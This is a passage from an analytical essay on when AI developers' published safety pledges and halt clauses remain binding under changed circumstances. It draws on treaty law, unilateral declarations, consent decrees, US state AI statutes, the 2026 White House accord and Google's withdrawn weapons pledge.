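- *Breach by the other side.* Variant C did violate the treaty, but only from the moment Czechoslovakia diverted the river, five months after Hungary's notice. The earlier construction work was lawful preparation, so Hungary had acted too soon.
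- *New environmental law.* The Court held that the two states could bring new standards into the project through Articles 15 and 19, and that these standards did not end the treaty.

The answer on necessity suggests that a developer might be able to suspend a safety pledge without ending it. For instance, if a halt would disable the developer's defences during a cyberattack, the developer might be justified in using the model until the attack was over. It would then have to stop again.

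Hungary's remaining argument was that circumstances had fundamentally changed. It pointed to the end of the socialist economic integration that the treaty had served, both countries' move to market economies, the project's falling profitability, and advances in environmental knowledge and law. The Court accepted that politics had mattered in 1977, but it did not regard the political or economic system of the time as an essential basis of a treaty about energy, floods and navigation. It also found that profits might have fallen, but not by enough to radically transform the parties' obligations.

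Hungary's environmental argument was better, because scientists had learned a good deal since 1977. The Court still rejected it. The Court did not consider that the new developments could "be said to have been completely unforeseen". It also found that Articles 15, 19 and 20 were "designed to accommodate change", so the two states could have taken account of the new knowledge while carrying out the treaty.

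The Court set out some of the evidence of foresight when it dealt with necessity. Both countries had carried out many scientific and technical studies before they signed, and the three environmental articles showed that they were aware of the issue. Hungary objected that the studies were inadequate and that nobody in 1977 could have fully assessed the ecological effects. That seems fair, since someone can know that a dam may harm a river without foreseeing how, or how badly. But the objection has little force when a change must be "completely" unforeseen, because a change foreseen in outline does not meet that test. If the same standard applied to pledges, a developer that had written in general terms about improving knowledge of AI risk could hardly use that improvement as grounds for release.

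Binder (2022), in *The 25th Anniversary of the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Case*, argues that necessity and the grounds for ending treaties are of very limited use in dealing with environmental concerns. Hungary was trying to leave a treaty to prevent harm. A developer seeking release from a halt clause usually wants to continue doing what it had itself identified as dangerous, and it is hard to see why it should face an easier test than Hungary did. The developer might answer that halting would leave development to less careful rivals and so raise the overall risk. It would then be arguing, as Hungary did, that breaking its commitment would prevent harm, and it would have to prove this, which Hungary could not do.

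The International Court of Justice held, by eleven votes to four, that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty, so Hungary remained bound by it. But the Court did not order Hungary to build the second dam, at Nagymaros, which was one of its main construction duties. Both sides had in practice given up the plan to run the plants mainly at times of peak demand, and the Court said that without that plan there was "no longer any point" in building the dam. That duty had therefore lapsed in practice. The Court told the two states to negotiate in good faith and said that the treaty's purpose should prevail over its literal application.

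### What follows for a "living document"

The Danube judgment suggests that a developer makes release from its pledge harder when it calls its safety framework a "living document" and promises to revise it as the science improves. Although the phrase warns everyone that the pledge could change, it is also evidence that the developer foresaw changes in knowledge, and the promised revisions are its chosen way of dealing with them.

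Suppose a developer discovers, after a model has crossed a threshold, that its preferred security system does not stop skilled thieves. Under the reasoning in *Gabčíkovo*, it should revise its framework to require a better system, and the discovery would not release it from the duty to provide security. Articles 15 and 19 set a fixed aim of protecting the river and its surroundings but left the means open. A framework that states its aim as clearly gives outsiders a way to tell whether a revision adapts the pledge or abandons it.

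The comparison has two limits. First, Articles 15, 19 and 20 created duties, while "living document" may be only a label. A developer that uses the label but never sets up a process for revision has shown that it foresaw change but has provided no way to adapt. Second, Hungary could change the joint plan only with Czechoslovakia's agreement, while a developer can usually revise its framework alone. Calling a pledge a living document may therefore help a developer argue that it has amended the pledge, even though it weakens any claim to be released from it.

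### When a government's statement binds it

International law covers promises that a state makes alone, as well as treaties. The leading cases began in 1973, when Australia and New Zealand each brought proceedings against France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France did not appear in court. While the cases were pending, French officials began to announce that the tests planned for 1974 would be the last above ground.

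France's early announcements were cautious. In June 1974 the President's office said only that France would "be in a position" to move to underground tests after that summer. The French embassy in Wellington said in a note that the coming tests would "in the normal course of events" be the last of their type. But in July the President told a press conference, without any such qualification, that this round would be the last. In October the Minister of Defence said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone remarked that he had left out "in the normal course of events", he agreed that he had.

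In the Australian case, the International Court of Justice (1974) held that these statements together bound France. A public statement binds a state if the state intends to be bound, even if it receives nothing in return and no other state accepts the statement or replies to it. A court infers the intention from the words and the circumstances, and it narrowly interprets any statement that limits the state's freedom of action. The obligation rests on good faith, so other states may trust the statement and require the state to honour it.

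Australia had argued that the announcements were not a firm undertaking, and France had never accepted that any legal rule required it to stop testing. The Court nevertheless found that France had given an undertaking to the whole international community. The Court considered that Australia had in effect achieved its aim of ending the tests.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, later turned this reasoning into general rules in its *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006). A declaration must be made in clear and specific terms by someone with authority to commit the state, and the reactions of other states also matter. One of the Commission's examples is the declaration on the Suez Canal that Egypt addressed to the entire international community in April 1957. Egypt issued it after the closure that disrupted the voyage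 in *Transatlantic*. Another example is a set of statements about nuclear weapons that the permanent members of the UN Security Council made to other states in April 1995. The states without such weapons doubted that the statements were binding, and the Commission remarked that the content of the statements justified their doubts.

These rules offer a sensible way to decide which of a developer's statements to treat as pledges, although a developer is not a state and the rules do not make its pledges legally enforceable. For example, "We will stop training until these safeguards exist" is clear and specific, unlike "We expect to slow down where appropriate." If a developer first hedges a promise and then repeats it without the hedge, as France did, outsiders have good reason to take the later version seriously. A chief executive's interviews could likewise form part of the pledge when they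 agree with the published text.

### When a state may take a declaration back

The International Court of Justice added that France had not made its undertaking in reliance on "an arbitrary power of reconsideration". France could not simply change its mind, but the Court did not say what would count as a good reason for doing so. Guiding Principle 10 takes up that question. It prohibits arbitrary revocation and names three considerations:

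1. any terms in the declaration about revoking it;
2. how far those to whom the state owes the obligation have relied on it;
3. how far there has been a fundamental change of circumstances.

The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that a change of circumstances counts only within the strict limits of Article 62, so a change that the state foresaw does not qualify here either. That would end a claim under a treaty, but under Principle 10 the other considerations remain, and the Commission describes its list as open-ended. A state that foresaw the change might still revoke its declaration without acting arbitrarily if, for example, the declaration allowed revocation after a year's notice and nobody had relied on it.

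Reliance can also strengthen an obligation. If a government dropped plans to regulate a dangerous capability because a developer had promised to halt on reaching it, the developer's later withdrawal would look more arbitrary than if nobody had relied on the promise. But the Commission assigns no weights to its considerations, and the commentary contains no worked example of a state revoking a declaration, so two reasonable people could apply Principle 10 to the same pledge and disagree.

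### Overcrowding in a Boston jail

American courts have a more structured approach to promises that bind public bodies for years. Many lawsuits over prisons, schools and hospitals end in a consent decree, a settlement that has the force of a judgment once a judge approves it. A decree often protects people who enter the institution long after the original parties signed. If circumstances change, the public body can ask the court to modify the decree.

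In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1992) considered what happens when the public body foresaw the change. Inmates of a Boston jail had sued over its conditions, and in 1979 the officials responsible agreed to a decree for a new jail with one person in each cell. By 1985 it was clear that the planned building would be too small. According to a brief from the Department of Justice, the trial court let the parties enlarge the plan to 435 cells, citing the "unanticipated increase in jail population", but insisted on single occupancy. The number of cells later rose to 453.

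In July 1989, while the jail was still under construction, the sheriff asked the trial court for permission to put two men in each of 197 cells. He cited the rising number of detainees and *Bell v. Wolfish*, a 1979 Supreme Court decision that had upheld double occupancy at another jail. The court refused. It applied a test from a 1932 antitrust case, which allowed a decree to be changed only for a "grievous wrong evoked by new and unforeseen conditions", and found that the overcrowding was neither new nor unforeseen.

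The U.S. Supreme Court held that this test was too rigid for decrees that reform institutions, and sent the case back. A party that wants to modify such a decree must first show a significant change in the facts or the law. A change in the facts may be enough if it makes compliance substantially more onerous, if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable, or if enforcing the decree unchanged would harm the public interest. The modification must then be limited to resolving the problems that the change created.

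The inmates had urged the Court to allow modification only for changes that were both unforeseen and unforeseeable. It declined, because parties cannot be expected to anticipate every difficulty that might arise during the life of a decree. It was stricter about changes that a party had actually anticipated. Ordinarily a court should not modify a decree because of them. A party that clearly anticipated the change, and agreed to the decree anyway, bears a "heavy burden" and must convince the court that:

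1. it agreed to the decree in good faith;
2. it made a reasonable effort to comply;
3. it should nonetheless be relieved of the undertaking under Rule 60(b), the federal rule on reopening final judgments, which permits relief when continuing to apply a judgment would no longer be equitable.

The trial court then had to consider whether the officials had foreseen the rise in the jail's population. Justice Stevens, dissenting in *Rufo* with Justice Blackmun, endorsed the more flexible standard but thought that the trial court's findings already justified its refusal to modify the decree. Judges who accept the standard can evidently still disagree about how it applies to the same facts. *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell* (Goldfarb, 1997) reported that lower courts were also divided over how far to apply the standard outside institutional reform, for example to antitrust decrees.

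A developer could be asked to show the same things. The evidence of good faith would be what its leaders said privately when they published the pledge. If they had already decided never to halt, the claim should fail at once. The evidence of effort would be when the developer began work on the safeguards, how many people it assigned and whether it slowed its training runs as the threshold approached. The developer would also have to explain why fairness or the public interest required a change, and keep that change small. For example, a developer worried about a rival might ask to continue safety research on the model during the halt, which is a much smaller change than selling it.

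### Four strengths of the rule

The rules on contracts, treaties, declarations and decrees each give foresight a different weight. Where foresight creates a presumption that the promisor accepted the risk, the promisor can rebut it by showing that it never did. Under *Rufo*, foresight places a heavy burden on the party seeking relief, but a party that accepted the risk may still obtain relief because of how it has behaved and what the decree now requires of it.

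| Strength | Effect of foresight | Where it applies | What the promisor can still argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete bar | The claim fails | *Lloyd v. Murphy*, for foreseeable changes; Article 62, for changes the parties actually foresaw | That the change is not the one it foresaw |
| Presumption | The court assumes that the promisor accepted the risk | English law on events the parties actually foresaw, according to *Chitty on Contracts* | That other evidence shows a different intention |
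| Heavy burden | Relief is exceptional | *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail*, for changes a party actually anticipated | That it acted in good faith, tried to comply and should still have relief |
| One factor | Foresight counts against the promisor alongside everything else | *Transatlantic*; *The Sea Angel*; Principle 10 of the International Law Commission | That the other factors outweigh it |

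There is a good case for applying the complete bar to safety pledges. The developer wrote the pledge alone and could have added an exception at any time before the trigger. Once a valuable model is ready, the developer's managers will be under great pressure to find an excuse, and they are usually the first to decide whether it is good enough. A flat rule leaves them less room to argue for an exception. Outsiders can also apply it with little more than the pledge and the developer's published statements, which are usually all they can see.

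Its main drawback is that it penalises candour. A developer loses an excuse for each risk it describes, so one that writes two vague pages keeps most of its excuses, unlike one that publishes a long and honest account of what might go wrong. Extending the bar to everything foreseeable would remove that advantage, but it would also rule out nearly every claim, including some that deserve to succeed. For example, a halt clause might accidentally prohibit the experiments needed to build the missing safeguards. If the developer had noticed that possibility and published the clause anyway, a complete bar would hold it to the clause even though this would protect nobody.

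The heavy burden deals with both problems. A candid developer that has made a real effort can still obtain relief, and the relief can be limited to the part of the pledge that has stopped working. The developer must also produce evidence about its intentions, spending and preparations that it would otherwise keep to itself. The Supreme Court designed the burden for undertakings that, like safety pledges, last for years and protect people outside the negotiations.

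The obvious objection to applying *Rufo* to a developer is that the sheriff had to persuade an independent court, and the inmates' lawyers could answer him. A developer that assessed its own good faith and efforts would probably rate both highly. This problem is worse if foresight is only one factor, since a developer could weigh the factors however it liked. A presumption is not much safer, because a developer can always say afterwards that it had meant its pledge to depend on its rivals' conduct.

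A combination of the complete bar and the heavy burden seems to fit best. The complete bar should apply to the danger named in the pledge, since the arrival of that danger is the trigger. The heavy burden is fairer for surrounding conditions that the developer foresaw, such as competition or a lack of regulation, provided that the developer publishes its evidence and someone independent judges whether it is enough. If nobody independent will judge it, the developer should keep the pledge.

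## To whom a safety pledge is owed, and what a power to amend it changes

A person who receives a contractual promise can sue if the promisor breaks it, and can also release the promisor from it. A published safety pledge usually has no such recipient, so no one can release the developer from it, and someone who objects when the developer drops it may have no right to sue.

The contemplation rule can apply to a pledge with no second party, since it depends only on what the promisor foresaw. It is harder to say whether the developer owes it to anyone to keep the pledge. If it doesn't, or if it is free to rewrite the pledge whenever it likes, arguing about whether it has been released from the pledge may have no practical point.

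### Who could bring a claim

Few of the groups that may rely on a safety pledge will have a contract that includes it. For the others, the best claim is often promissory estoppel, a doctrine that lets a court enforce a promise because someone relied on it, even if that person gave nothing in return. Under the usual American test, in section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a promise is binding if the promisor should reasonably have expected it to lead someone to act or refrain from acting, it did so, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. The court may limit the remedy "as justice requires", for example by making the promisor repay the person's losses rather than keep the promise.

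| Possible claimant | Legal route | What the claimant would have to show | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Contract or promissory estoppel | The pledge was a term of employment, or the employee took or kept the job because of it | Lost pay |
| Investor | Securities law | A statement that mattered to investors was false when the developer made it, and the investor lost money | Damages |
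| Customer | Contract or consumer deception law | The contract included the pledge, or the pledge misled the customer and cost them money | Refund or damages, sometimes a court order |
| Government | Contract, promissory estoppel or a statute | The developer made a definite promise that the government paid for or relied on, or it broke the law | Damages, penalties or a court order |
| Member of the public | Usually none before harm occurs | A personal loss that the law recognises | Damages for that loss |

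Employees may have the best evidence of reliance. A researcher who turned down a better-paid job because a developer had promised to halt can point to that decision. But a court will hold the developer only to what it promised. In *Local 1330 v. United States Steel* (1980), steelworkers in Youngstown, Ohio, argued that the company had promised to keep their plants open as long as they were profitable, and that they had worked to make them so. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the plants had not met that condition.

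Even if the researcher won, the court would probably award lost pay without restricting the model. Employees have more influence when they report what they know. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a law on developers of the most advanced models, includes whistleblower protections, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes. Anthropic has also expanded its internal channels for reporting breaches of its framework, and lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach.

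Breaking a safety pledge does not in itself defraud investors, though publishing one with no intention of keeping it could. Courts are also reluctant to treat statements of principle as statements of fact. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had violated its ethics code, and shareholders sued over the company's public promotion of that code. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017 and called such codes "inherently aspirational". A safety framework with thresholds, tests and named safeguards is more specific, so a court might be more willing to treat it as a statement of fact, especially where it describes what the developer already does.

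Companies selling shares to the public for the first time face a stricter rule. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover for a material misstatement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to mislead them. This could soon matter for Anthropic, whose filing for such a sale has leaked, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. But investors sue to recover losses, so they have nothing to claim if the share price rises when a developer drops an expensive pledge.

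A customer's contract often states that it is the whole agreement, which excludes the safety framework unless the contract mentions it. A bank or hospital might have enough bargaining power to insist on including the framework. Other customers would have to turn to consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC does not need to show that a customer lost money, but private claimants under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. Someone who paid for a chatbot and received a working one would struggle to prove such a loss.

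Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, gave General Motors tax reductions for its Willow Run plant, then sued when the company decided to move the plant's production to Texas. The trial judge held that the company had promised to keep the work there. The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed in 1993. It regarded the company's statements as the usual talk of a business seeking a tax reduction, and one of them had mentioned "favorable market demand" as a condition. A government that gives something up because of a halt clause would be wise to get the clause into a signed agreement first.

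The public has a strong moral claim, since a safety pledge exists to protect it, but its legal claim is the weakest. Californians once had more power to sue. In 2002, the Supreme Court of California allowed Marc Kasky, an activist, to go ahead with a suit against Nike over its public defence of working conditions in its suppliers' factories, although he claimed no loss of his own. Two years later, voters restricted such private suits to people who had lost money or property. The state's Attorney General can still sue without such a loss, and has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

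Most of these claims would lead to a payment, and a developer with a very valuable model might pay rather than keep the pledge. A regulator with the power to enforce the pledge itself would be harder to ignore.

### What the statutes add

SB 53 goes some way towards this. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a safety framework. A frontier developer is one that trains models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The words "comply with" turn what the developer chose to write into a legal duty, and nobody has to prove reliance. An outside group's complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model is based on that duty.

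Only the Attorney General can enforce it, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is small for a company with billions in revenue, though a public finding that it broke the law could harm it more than the penalty would.

SB 53 also requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material modification, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, and it does not list acceptable reasons or require anyone's approval. Because the 30 days run from the change, a developer could weaken its halt clause, release the model the next day, and disclose and justify the change three weeks later.

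A developer must at least be honest about why it changed a pledge. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer attributed a change to new research when its executives had discussed only a rival's launch date, it could be liable for the explanation even though the law permitted the change.

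New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Legislators amended the act to follow SB 53 closely. Like SB 53, it requires developers to comply with their own frameworks and to justify any changes within 30 days.

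The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires more of the developers that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to implement their frameworks and to record how and why they make each change. They must give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, an unredacted copy of any update within five business days of confirming it.

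The code also limits what a change can achieve. Signatories may continue to develop a model, or put it on the market, only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. A developer that deleted its halt clause would still have this duty. But it writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could try to loosen those instead. The AI Office would then see both the old and new criteria and could ask for an explanation.

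For the documents they cover, these rules largely replace release from a pledge with a regulated process for amending it. SB 53 has no general excuse for changed circumstances. A developer that finds its framework unworkable must comply with it until it changes it. The developer has little reason to argue frustration when it can publish a new version with a short statement of reasons.

But a safety pledge may not be in the document that the law regulates. Williams and Freund mention in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations. The duty to comply may therefore apply to that framework and not to the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. If so, a pledge that appears only in the policy is an ordinary public statement, and SB 53's procedure for changes does not cover it.

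The American statutes also don't provide a test for whether a justification is good, so the contemplation rule is still useful. Suppose a developer justifies weaker safeguards by saying that its rivals have none. A reader can compare that with what the developer wrote when it made the pledge. If it had already described a market where rivals lacked safeguards, it is citing a circumstance it knew about and accepted at the time.

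### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord has four layers:

- internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, including controls to stop it from hacking other systems;
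- an internal team to check that those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding".

Mascellino, the Council on Foreign Relations and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) report no terms for withdrawing from the accord, amending it or ending it. By contrast, the companies that made the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) under President Biden intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. A company could now argue that laws such as SB 53 have replaced some of those commitments.

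The signatories of the 2026 accord wrote that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time, but that they were committed to the layers "regardless of whether this is required of companies". Under the contemplation rule, it would be very hard for a signatory to withdraw on the ground that Congress had failed to act, because the signatories had considered that possibility when they made the commitment.

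It is harder to say whether a rival's withdrawal would free the other companies from the pledge. All six signed together, so one of them could say that it had relied on the others taking part. But under the accord, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That sounds like six separate commitments, which weakens the case for release.

It is debatable whether the accord contains a promise. Connor Martin, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury. He points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and that they use "will" only for their plan to meet regularly. No one could prove that a company had breached a statement of belief. Martin's reading of that sentence is fair, but the accord's later wording about being committed is firmer.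 The companies have since accepted a deadline for steps that will be easy to check. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that all six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

### A promise the promisor can rewrite

A developer could reply that it promised only to follow the policy until it adopts another one, because it wrote the pledge, told everyone that the pledge might change, and can publish a new version tomorrow. Someone who can end a duty at will does not need a court's permission to escape it, so on this argument neither the law of release nor the contemplation rule applies.

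Contract law supports this argument. If a promise leaves performance entirely up to the person making it, as in "I will pay you £100 unless I decide not to", courts call it illusory and will not enforce it.

But courts do not treat every power of amendment this way. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company had told its managers it would find them other posts if their jobs disappeared, so long as its business plan did not materially change. It later ended the policy, after several months' notice, to become more flexible and competitive. The Supreme Court of California allowed this on condition that the employer had kept the policy for a reasonable time, gave reasonable notice and left alone any benefits that employees had already earned. The court reasoned that a promise is not illusory if requirements such as fairness and notice limit the power to change it.

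Two cases about arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces a court, show when a promise usually still binds a party that can amend it. Halliburton required its employees to take disputes to arbitration and kept the right to change the scheme. The Supreme Court of Texas upheld the scheme in 2002 because no change could affect a dispute that the company already knew about, and the company had to give ten days' notice before ending the scheme. In *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2012), a federal appeals court applying Texas law refused to enforce a similar scheme because the employer could change the terms for disputes that had already arisen, which made its own promise to arbitrate illusory.

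The same line makes sense for safety pledges, with the trigger as the dividing point. If a developer revises its pledge after a model has crossed the threshold, the revision should apply only to later models. A developer that claims the power to rewrite a duty after it falls due is in the same position as 24 Hour Fitness. It may be right that the pledge never bound it, but it then has to admit that it published an empty pledge.

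The remaining cases are amendments made in the weeks just before the trigger, when a developer can see that a duty is coming but has not yet incurred it. The date alone will not settle these cases, so the reason for the change has to count. The developer may have learned something about the risk or the safeguards, and changed the means while keeping the aim. Or it may have learned only that the duty will be burdensome, and amended the pledge to avoid it. A useful test is whether it would have made the same change if the trigger were still two years away.

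Some changes in Anthropic's own log are easier to classify than others. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse. This lightened the duty, but the stated reason was the quality of the evidence, and Anthropic did not claim that the longer interval excused the earlier delay.

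The change of 14 May 2025 is less clear. Anthropic narrowed its AI Safety Level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, then activated the standard eight days later. The previous version had already excluded insiders working for a state, and Anthropic called the revision minor. The change may have sensibly corrected a standard that was too strict. But it reduced a duty that was about to fall due, and a developer that does this owes its readers a fuller explanation than it would at another time.

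The developer's argument also leaves out the people who relied on the old version. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course. The company had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent, but began doing so anyway. It then rewrote its privacy policy to permit this and applied the new policy to information it had collected under the old one. The FTC alleged that this retroactive change was an unfair practice, and the company settled. Gateway had written its policy alone, as a developer writes its framework, but that did not allow it to take back assurances customers had already acted on.

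Under the International Law Commission's Guiding Principle 10, others' reliance on a declaration also counts against a state that withdraws it. For a developer, much depends on the impression it gave. Williams and Freund write that many people took Anthropic's pause commitment to be binding, although a footnote contained an escape clause, and that the company failed to correct them. What its staff told outsiders matters for the same reason. A developer that benefits when people believe its pledge is firm should not be able to rely later on a power of amendment that it did not make prominent.

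The argument succeeds in one situation. If a developer states its power to amend as prominently as the pledge, uses that power long before any trigger and gives notice, it has kept its word and needs no release. Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that a company will not follow in practice. That is a good reason to amend early, but it does not justify waiting until the duty is due.

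### Google's pledge on weapons

Google made a pledge of this kind and later withdrew it. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and that June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. They listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. Pichai called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". He also wrote of a "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

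The pledge had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. They also noted how far the technology had spread since 2018. The new principles refer to human oversight, international law and human rights, but do not exclude weapons.

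If Google had claimed release on these grounds, it should have lost. It made the pledge during a dispute over a military contract, so it plainly had the demand for military AI in mind. It could also foresee international competition, because China had announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. That November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, said publicly that China would catch up with the United States within a few years.

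Google's change is better described as an amendment to its pledge, and its case is stronger on that basis. It had warned readers that the principles could change, and it kept the ban for more than six years. But Pichai had said they might change as Google learned more. The spread of AI is a reason to revisit principles written in 2018, but it does not explain why Google had to drop the weapons ban in particular. Competition might explain that, but Google knew about competition when it made the pledge.

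The timing test gives no clear answer here because a ban on weapons work has no trigger. It applies every day, so Google could not have amended it before the duty fell due. A change to a standing ban would have to be judged by whether the developer gave notice of it, as a change to a halt clause is judged by whether it came before the trigger. Google could have announced the change a year ahead, which would have given its staff time to object or leave.

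Hardly anyone could have sued Google, and public criticism was almost the only sanction available. An engineer who had joined the company because of the ban might have argued promissory estoppel, but would have had trouble proving a financial loss. SB 53's rules on changing a framework would probably not have applied, because Google's principles predate the law and cover a different subject.

### Resolutions and expected temptation

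Criticism of this kind is moral and needs a standard that does not depend on who can sue. The philosopher Richard Holton offers one in his work on resolutions, brought together in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). He uses "resolution" to mean an intention someone forms to withstand desires they expect to have later.

One of Holton's examples is a man who resolves to go running in the mornings. When the alarm goes off, staying in bed seems the better idea. Holton thinks that temptation often works like this, by changing what people judge to be best as well as what they want. If the man reopens the question whenever his judgement shifts, his resolution will fail on the mornings for which he made it. Holton therefore argues that it can be rational not to reconsider a resolution when faced with the temptation it was meant to defeat. The man could reasonably reconsider if he broke his ankle,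 because he did not make the resolution to overcome injuries, and running on the ankle would defeat the purpose of the resolution.

The contemplation rule is a close parallel. A developer that writes a halt clause expects it may one day have a powerful model ready to sell, unfinished safeguards and a rival close behind. Its executives may then sincerely believe the world will be safer if a careful company releases the model first. They could be right, but the clause was written for people in their position, and their sincerity is poor evidence that anything unexpected has happened.

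A common objection is that resolving to do something cannot make it a good idea. If halting would do more harm than good, the developer seems irrational to stick to its decision. Holton replies that he is defending a habit of not reconsidering, and does not claim that a resolution adds a new reason to act. People with this habit will sometimes miss a good reason to change course, but they accept this because they would otherwise give in far more often. That seems a reasonable trade for a company whose mistake could injure many people.

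The runner can put on his shoes without reconsidering whether to run, but a large developer cannot avoid reconsidering its pledge. SB 53 requires it to review its framework every year, and its directors have to consider the company's interests. The developer can still limit a review to changing duties that have not yet fallen due. Unlike the runner, it can also give the decision to people who gain nothing from the model's release.

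The runner who stays in bed wrongs nobody else, and he will probably regret it by the afternoon. A developer that drops a safety pledge has told other people what it would do, so it needs a better reason than the runner does. It may also never regret the decision, because the profits from the model will continue and the executives who wrote the pledge may have left. Later regret is often a sign that temptation distorted a person's judgement, but a company's satisfaction with dropping a pledge is no evidence that it was right to do so.

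## Deciding what a developer foresaw, and in how much detail

Holton's runner can easily tell a broken ankle from a cold morning. A developer's reasons for dropping a pledge are harder to classify as foreseen or unforeseen, because most events are partly expected and partly new. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the developer is bound, if one describes the event more specifically than the other.

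A judge can limit this disagreement by settling five points in order:

1. the date of the pledge;
2. the evidence of what the developer knew and expected on that date;
3. the event, described at three levels: its kind, its scale (how large it was or how fast it came) and its combination with other events;
4. the level on which the pledge depended;
5. whether the developer foresaw the event at that level.

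The judge should choose the level from the pledge and the developer's reasons for making it, without regard to which side the choice favours.

### Fixing the date and collecting the evidence

The relevant date is when the developer last chose to make the promise. If it reissues its framework with the same halt clause, it promises again, knowing everything it has learned since the previous version. Similarly, in the fishing-licence case, Maritime knew about the licences when it renewed the hire. A developer that republished its halt clause in 2026 could not rely on a change that had become obvious in 2025.

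Reissuing a pledge regularly also keeps it from becoming easier to escape as it ages. In a master's thesis on trade law, Mykolska observes that the more time has passed since a state made a promise, the less likely it is that the state foresaw recent developments. The same is true of a developer that has not reissued its safety pledge for five years. Developers could avoid this problem by using SB 53's annual review to confirm their pledges.

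The evidence from that date varies in weight:

- *The text of the pledge.* If the text names a danger, the developer plainly had it in mind. Escape clauses are useful evidence too. A developer that wrote an exception for one event was thinking about exceptions, so it will struggle to explain why it wrote none for a closely related event.
- *The stated reasons.* Launch announcements and interviews often explain what the developer expected from its rivals, from governments and from its own research.
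- *Drafts and internal messages.* These can show that the company considered an exception and rejected it. The developer holds them, and should produce them if it wants release.
- *Staff writing.* An essay by someone who helped to write the pledge is good evidence. A post by a researcher on another team shows only that somebody at the company had thought of the risk.
- *Forecasts then in circulation.* Surveys, forecasting tournaments and government reports help to show what was foreseeable. They show what the developer actually contemplated only if it cited them, paid for them or took part in them.

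The judge should give little weight to anything written after the trigger. By then the developer's executives have a motive to remember a narrower promise, and its critics know how events turned out.

### A change in hat fashions

One rule in trade law depends on how one describes an unforeseen development. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty, countries promised each other lower import duties. Article XIX lets a country suspend such a promise if, "as a result of unforeseen developments" and of the promise itself, imports increase so much that they cause or threaten serious injury to its producers. The country may suspend the promise only to the extent and for the time needed to prevent or repair the injury.

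The first dispute under the article was about hats. At Geneva in 1947 the United States agreed to lower its duties on some women's fur felt hats and hat bodies. These were worth $9 to $24 a dozen, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard, *Ladies' Hats (US Duties)*, 1950). Hat styles then changed, and imports in 1948–50 rose well above their 1946 and 1947 levels. The United States withdrew the concession from 1 December 1950, and Czechoslovakia complained. A working party of GATT countries reported on the dispute, often called the Hatters' Fur case, in 1951.

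*Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, a guide from the World Trade Organization, GATT's successor, sets out the working party's reasoning. Every member except the United States agreed that a development is unforeseen if it happened after the negotiation and one could not reasonably expect that the negotiators "could and should have foreseen" it. The working party agreed that a change in hat styles did not meet this definition. But it found that the American authorities could not reasonably have foreseen how much the change would affect competition, so the condition was satisfied.

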